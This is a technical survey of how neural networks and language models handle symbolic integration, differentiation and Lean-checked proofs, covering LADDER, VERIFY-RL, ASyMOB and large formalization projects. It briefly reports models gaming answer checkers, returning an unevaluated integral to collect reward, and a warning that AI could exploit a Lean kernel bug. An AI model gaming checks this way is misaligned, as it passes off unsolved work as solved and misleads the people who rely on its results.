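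The researchers did not run the 2019 model on the same 10,000 problems, so this test doesn't show which system solves more. AlphaIntegrator did better on the robustness tests. When problems were multiplied or divided by whole numbers, AlphaIntegrator failed at most 0.2% of the time with a beam width of 5. The published rates for the 2019 model, with a beam width of 10, are 5.8% and 12.0%. On a·e^(bx), AlphaIntegrator failed 6.2% of the time and the 2019 model 20.8%.

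### The limits of the rules

A network can't solve an integral if no sequence of the available rules leads to the answer. John and colleagues tested SymPy's 24 rules on 1,832 textbook problems from Rubi's test suite, using SymPy's own rule order, one learned by imitation and one learned by reinforcement learning. All three solved fewer than half of the problems. The researchers attribute this to SymPy having too few rules, since Rubi has more than 6,700. But a network that had to choose among thousands of rules would be much harder to train, because it would rarely use most of them during training.

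The way a program handles the pieces of a problem can matter as much as the number of rules. A program that integrates each term separately fails on Fateman's example:

−3e^(−x³)/x² − 4e^(−x³)/x⁵

But integrating the second term by parts gives e^(−x³)/x⁴ + 3·∫e^(−x³)/x² dx, and the remaining integral cancels the first term. A program that keeps track of the whole expression could therefore solve this with ordinary rules, provided it detects the cancellation.

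The showcase integral from the 2019 paper could cause a different problem. A network might choose the substitution u = 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². The program would then have to recognize the degree-eight polynomial under the root as 1 − u², but AlphaIntegrator's program searches for places where the expression for u appears as written. The 2019 model didn't need this step because it wrote the answer directly.

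These limits are much less serious for the ranking system in Maple. It ranks whole integration methods, including Maple's version of Risch's algorithm, so as long as it eventually tries every method, it can solve every integral Maple can, but no others.

A network that does the integration itself can be less reliable than a symbolic integrator, even when exact code prepares the problem and checks the answer. *Func-JEPA* (2026) uses exact code to split sums, simplify powers of trigonometric functions and substitute inner functions, then leaves the integration to a network. SymPy confirmed the network's answers on 91.7% of 300 test problems and 20 of 30 harder ones, while SymPy's own integrator solved 99.3% and all 30. The network's unconfirmed answers were usually close. Of all its answers on the test problems, 99.3% gave the area between −π and π to within 1%. That may be accurate enough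 for someone who needs a number, but not for someone who needs the exact formula.

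## Language models that work through integrals and proofs

A language model is a transformer that learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, including books, web pages and program code. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can both integrate x²·eˣ and write out the steps, although nobody designed them specifically for calculus. In the systems described in the previous section, a network chose the steps and a symbolic program did the algebra. A language model can do both tasks itself, and it can make mistakes in either.

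### Four changes since 2019

The 2019 model trained only on problems paired with answers. A language model's training text also contains textbooks, worked solutions and code, so it includes the sum rule both as a stated rule and in many applications.

Language models also write intermediate steps. The 2019 model, which had to start writing the answer immediately, could integrate 14·cos(58x) and 46·cos(84x) separately but failed on their sum. A language model can first write that 14/58 is 7/29 and that 46/84 is 23/42, then combine these into the answer. Each written result becomes part of its input, so it doesn't have to keep track of everything in one pass through its layers. It can likewise write out each round of a loop, such as those in a Collatz step.

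Training rewards have also changed. Lample and Charton's training rewarded only the recorded form of an answer. Many language models now go through reinforcement learning in which a program checks the finished answer and gives the full reward to any correct form.

Some language models can run code. For example, a model can write a short program that calls SymPy and continue its answer once it has the output.

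### LADDER: practising on easier integrals

Reinforcement learning only works on problems that a model sometimes solves. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, and training compares each answer's reward r with the group's:

advantage = (r − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

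Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, got around this by having a language model write easier versions of hard integrals:

1. The model lists ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator.
2. The program picks three to five of these at random and asks the model for ten variants at once.
3. The model makes variants of the variants, up to three levels down.
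4. The model being trained attempts the variants, a program checks its answers, and GRPO adjusts its weights.

When Simonds and Yoshiyama simply asked the model for easier integrals, it produced many near-copies. To get a wider range, they varied the randomness of its output and told it to think like Euler or Gauss.

They give this example of a path from the original problem to the easiest variant:

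(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x²

The example works less well than intended. The original problem's denominator is (x² + 1)², so the problem simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), which is also the second variant. The first variant is much harder than the original, since its antiderivative needs logarithms and inverse tangents involving √2. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than their parents. In one experiment, a symbolic program took more than five seconds on about 8% of variants, which they counted as effectively unsolvable. Such variants waste computing time but do little harm, because a problem the model never solves has no effect on training.

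### LADDER's answer check

The checker picks five random points between −10 and 10, replacing any that are close to a singularity, and places an interval of length 0.1 around each. On each interval, it compares the change in the model's answer with a numerical estimate of the area under the integrand. The answer passes if the two agree to within 1% on all five intervals.

Early in the project, models sometimes gave answers that avoided solving the problem. For example, they returned the original integral unevaluated, which is technically a correct antiderivative. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

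A tolerance of 1% also accepts some wrong formulas. The 2019 model's integral of 2x⁴² + 22 contained 469 where the correct number was 473. Its derivative is 2x⁴² + 21.81, which is never more than 0.85% off, so it would pass at any five points. An occasional false reward probably does little damage in training, but a test score should come from a stricter check.

### LADDER's scores

The first experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with three billion parameters. Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 university-level integrals, about half of them written by GPT-4o, and used 10 for training and 100 for testing. They generated about 5,000 variants from the 10 training problems, and only five of the variants matched a test problem.

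| Llama 3.2 3B | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training, 1 attempt | 1% |
| Before training, 10 attempts | 2% |
| Trained on the 10 problems alone | at most 3%, then 0% |
| Trained on the variants | 82% |

The 1% starting score exaggerates the gain, because the researchers chose only problems that GPT-4o could solve and Llama could not. The last two rows are a more informative comparison, because both runs used the same settings and only the one with easier variants learned anything. The trained model still had trouble with integrals that need several techniques at once.

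The second experiment used the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, an annual contest in which students have 20 minutes to solve 20 integrals. Most students solve between 3 and 6, and about 14 is usually enough to qualify. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 50%. After further training on 9,000 variants of problems from the 2010 to 2024 exams, it averaged 73% over three runs. GPT-4o scored 42% and OpenAI's o1 scored 80%.

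Simonds and Yoshiyama then let the model practise during the test. For each problem it had failed, they generated about 800 variants, trained the model on them for up to 100 steps, and then restored its earlier weights. This raised the score to 90%, a gain of three or four problems. When they used the same method on the model that had not practised on old exams, it solved none of these extra problems.

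The paper warns that the 90% is not comparable to o1's 80%. A problem counted as solved if the checker found a correct answer at any point during the extra training, while o1 had one attempt and no checker. The 90% is more comparable to Lample and Charton's accuracy with 50 candidates. Checking many attempts is a reasonable way to use a solver when answers are easy to check, but this method took a separate training run for each hard integral.

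### Practice problems from a program

A program can also write the easier problems, which makes it possible to guarantee that they are easier. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, did this for differentiation. To differentiate sin(cos(x²)), one needs the derivative of cos(x²), and for that the derivative of x². Their program breaks each problem down in this way. It accepts a smaller problem only if it passes three tests:

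- The smaller problem is less deeply nested, except that terms of a sum may be equally deep.
- Its derivative appears in the derivative of the larger one.
- The chain, product or sum rule connects the two.

Fifty hard problems yielded 847 for training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 57.0% to 79.6% overall and from 32% to 68% on the most deeply nested functions. The test had 20 problems per level, so a single run could only have given multiples of 5% for each level. The 32% and 68% must therefore be averages or come from a different set of problems.

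By these tests, 21.6% of the variants that a language model wrote in LADDER's style were invalid. Those variants may still be useful, because a practice problem can help without being a piece of the original. But relatedness did matter, since training on easier problems chosen at random raised the overall score only to 60.2%. Order also mattered. The model reached 79.6% when problems went from easy to hard and 64.8% when they went from hard to easy.

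Qasim and colleagues classified 21 errors after training, and eight of them were missing chain-rule factors, such as giving cos(x²) as the derivative of sin(x²). SymPy would make none of these mistakes. The method is also hard to extend to integration, which has no product or chain rule.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 kinds of automatically checked problem, including sorting, Sudoku and finding antiderivatives. As in 2019, a program creates each integration problem by starting with an answer and differentiating it, so these problems presumably have the same bias toward long problems with short answers.

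The program's new feature is that it adapts the difficulty to the model. Each kind of problem starts at its easiest level, and the program adds a harder level once the model gets 90% of the problems at the hardest current level right. For integrals, harder levels have bigger expression trees. When the range of difficulty was fixed instead, training stalled once the model had mastered an easy range, and most problems in a wide range were too hard for the model to learn anything from.

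The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was barely improving with more training on its old data. Their method raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the old training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics, programming and logic, so they don't measure how much the model improved at integration. In separate experiments, models trained on more kinds of problem consistently did better on 50 kinds they had not practised. Zeng and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity, since a single generator can produce endless examples. The tests on matrices and on Lample and Charton's three generators suggested the same.

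### Checking formulas without a simple test

An integral is unusually easy to check, because a checker can differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function, without needing a recorded answer. If the answer is a matrix or a set of inequalities, the checker often has to decide whether it is equivalent to a recorded one. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used rule-based checker was unreliable at this. They collected 168 cases in which it disagreed with o3, an OpenAI language model, and people judged that o3 was right in 94% of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't give either checker's overall error rate.

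Tests often avoid the problem by offering multiple-choice answers, but this makes them easier. A student given five possible antiderivatives can find the right one by differentiating each, without knowing how to integrate. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, an open model, fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some decline was inevitable because the models could no longer gain points by guessing among the options.

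### ASyMOB: changing problems the models can solve

Shalyt and colleagues built ASyMOB to see whether a model that solves a problem can also solve slightly altered versions of it. They began with 100 "seed" problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a large family of special functions. One of the integrals is

∫ eˣ(x − 1)/(x(x + eˣ)) dx from 1 to 2

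which equals log((2 + e²)/(2 + 2e)). The researchers added unspecified constants to each seed by hand, and a program then generated the rest. The benchmark has 35,368 problems including the seeds. The table shows how the program changes one seed, a limit as x approaches 0.

| Kind | Example | Answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (2·tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) | 100 |
| Symbolic | A·(2·tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A·e^(C/4) | 1,348 |
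| Numbers for all constants | the same with A = 17, B = 91, C = 57 | 17·e^(57/4) | 11,100 |
| One number | the seed with its exponent multiplied by 838,310 | e^(838310/4) | 3,490 |
| One disguised 1 | the seed with its exponent multiplied by sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx) | e^(1/4) | 3,490 |
| Several disguised 1s | every added constant replaced by an expression equal to 1 | e^(1/4) | 15,840 |

Most of the 11,100 problems are repeats with new random numbers, which show how much scores vary by chance. Each model got one attempt per problem. A program compared the model's answer with the recorded one, both by simplifying the difference between them and by evaluating the two formulas at five random sets of values.

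The researchers tested 13 language models, some both with and without code. The average success rate was 74.6% on the seeds and 46.8% on the whole benchmark. The table shows some of the scores without code, in percent. The total also includes the repeats with random numbers, which the "Numbers" column leaves out.

| Solver | Seeds | Symbolic | Numbers | Disguises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
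| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

The average fall depends on the mix of problems, because more than half of the benchmark consists of disguised versions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did very badly on these, while the top three models did slightly better on them than on the symbolic versions. All three write long reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to simplify a disguised problem first. This plausibly explains the gap, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

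Longer problems can't explain all the failures. In the mildest change, every added constant was 1, which lengthened some problems by only 3% or 4%, but some models' success fell by half or more. Memorized seeds don't explain much either. When the researchers put the seed and its answer in the prompt, three models improved by only 2% to 7% on versions with three added constants or three-digit numbers.

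Integrals were the hardest of the five topics, with an average success rate of 42.6%, compared with 59.5% for limits. DeepSeek-R1 did best on integrals, at 72.3%.

### SymPy's perfect score

SymPy's score appears to fall the most in the table, from an artificially high 100% to 39.2%. Shalyt and colleagues validated the seed problems with computer algebra, so they were unlikely to include one that SymPy couldn't solve.

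The same choice probably also helped SymPy on the altered versions, since they all come from problems it could solve. Its 39.2% may be higher than it would be on variants of problems chosen without using SymPy. The language models had no such advantage, and the best one scored twice as high. LADDER's experiment with Llama had the opposite bias, because its researchers picked problems that the model couldn't solve.

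### When running code helps

Five of the models could run Python. The researchers told each to use it in one run and forbade it in another.

| Model | Total without code (%) | Total with code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| o4-mini | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 69.5 |

GPT-4o gained the most from using code, especially on the repeats with random numbers, where its score rose from 21.6% to 59.3%. SymPy does exact arithmetic and GPT-4o often doesn't, so one would expect code to help there. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained a little. GPT-4.1's overall score fell, which doesn't fit the pattern that code helps weaker models.

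The strongest models gained nothing from using code, probably because the problems they fail are mostly ones that SymPy can't solve with a simple command either. Telling them to use Python may even have hurt their results, if a model passed a disguised integral straight to SymPy when it could have simplified the integral in writing. Using code also more than doubled the cost of testing o4-mini, from $799 to $1,849.

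One example shows a better way to combine language models with computer algebra systems. GPT-4o and the computer algebra systems had all failed on a certain integral. The researchers then told GPT-4o to simplify the integral with a substitution before using code, and Mathematica solved the simplified integral. This is a single case, however, and a person chose the strategy.

The 13 models behind these scores all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have done well on much harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems by leading mathematicians. According to *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), by mid-2026 the best models had scored above 50% on its first three tiers and 25% to 40% on the hardest tier.

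Specialized networks can still outperform general language models within their specialty. *PermuFormer* (2026) describes a small transformer for symbolic problems about permutations, which are reorderings of a list. On 150 sampled problems, it made no mistakes with mid-sized permutations, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only moderately accurate. The comparison is uneven because the general models had to work in an unfamiliar notation that suited the small one. But the small network also needed very few tokens per answer, while Gemini sometimes wrote more than 10,000.

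### Proofs that a program checks step by step

Differentiation can confirm that an antiderivative is correct, but it can't confirm that none exists or check most other mathematical claims. A proof assistant can check proofs of these claims. The most widely used one in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs.

To prove in Lean that sin(x²) is an antiderivative of 2x·cos(x²), one writes the claim in Lean's language and justifies it with the chain rule and the derivatives of sin x and x². A small program called the kernel checks that each of these facts applies and that together they prove exactly this claim. If a language model cites the product rule where it needs the chain rule, the proof fails, and the model can use the error message to try again. In principle, a model could also use Lean to prove that e^(x²) has no elementary antiderivative,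 by writing out the argument from Liouville's theorem.

People used to write computer-checked proofs by hand, which was very slow. In the mid-2000s, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed producing one for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem is 129 pages long. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete proof in the proof language Lean. The company's model Claude worked on it for 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

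Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate human project to formalize the theorem, compiled all 13.4 million lines and confirmed that the proof checks. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog about Lean, he writes that the proof follows published work from the 1990s and "adds nothing" to it. He had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem was correct, but he was impressed that a group of AI agents could turn thousands of pages of research mathematics into checked code in less than two weeks.

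The next month, the company Axiom Math did the same for a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one of the major theorems. Their proof takes a different route, so the job involved more than translation.

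In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* added a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in a form that other proofs can import. All three projects started from mathematics that people had already written down.

By contrast, OpenAI's October 2026 release consisted of 722 new mathematics papers. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is very weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so even if the errors were independent, all three would fall in papers without code about one time in six by chance.

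### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the paper says. For example, Lean's mathematical library sets the derivative of a function to 0 wherever the function has no derivative. Under this definition, the function that is −1 for negative x, 0 at 0 and 1 for positive x has derivative 0 everywhere, and Lean will accept a proof of this even though the function jumps at 0. Someone who used that definition for "antiderivative" would allow the same kind of false answer as the arctangent formula with a jump at π. The library has a stricter definition that avoids this, but a person or program has to choose it.

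The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state. It is larger for the classification, whose statement depends on definitions of families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and for research papers that introduce new definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

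Lean itself can also have faults. Xena mentions a kernel bug that came to light in the summer of 2026, and says that an AI trained to get proofs accepted could exploit such a bug, as LADDER's models exploited their checker. Xena recommends a series of tests for AI-written code. A proof that passes them is much better supported than one that only compiles, but Xena notes that nobody has yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers.

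Seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. But they fear that a rush to formalize everything would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

### Earlier claims about learned reasoning

Davis judged only that the 2019 model had learned no rules, and nothing from 2026 changes the evidence for or against that. Barket and colleagues took a broader view from Welleck's study, that deep learning lacks the structured reasoning symbolic mathematics needs. That view is now wrong about what systems built on neural networks can do. The kernel accepted every step of a proof of 43 million lines, in which each step has to fit the ones it depends on.

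The proof of Fermat depended on both the network and the kernel. The kernel can't suggest a single step, and random guesses would never have produced a proof of this size, so the network did more than guess. The kernel was also essential, because a model working without it that had a 99.9% probability of getting each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems right would have less than a one in a trillion chance of getting them all right. The work is divided in the same way in AlphaIntegrator, but that network only had to choose from a fixed list of actions, while a language model writing Lean has to find and state the intermediate theorems itself.

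A language model alone still can't provide the guaranteed exactness that Shafiq and colleagues see as the main advantage of computer algebra, but this matters less when a checker tests the model's answers before they reach the user.

The formal proofs are also weak evidence of how often current models get integrals wrong, because skill at proofs doesn't automatically carry over to calculation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, scored 46.3% on ASyMOB. The general model it was based on scored 45.4%, and DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, scored 78.3%.

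The roughly 400 OpenAI papers without Lean code may be a better test of unaided reasoning, because no kernel caught the model's mistakes. Three withdrawals would be a very low error rate, but the count includes only errors that somebody has found. Formalizing those papers would show how many of their arguments are valid.
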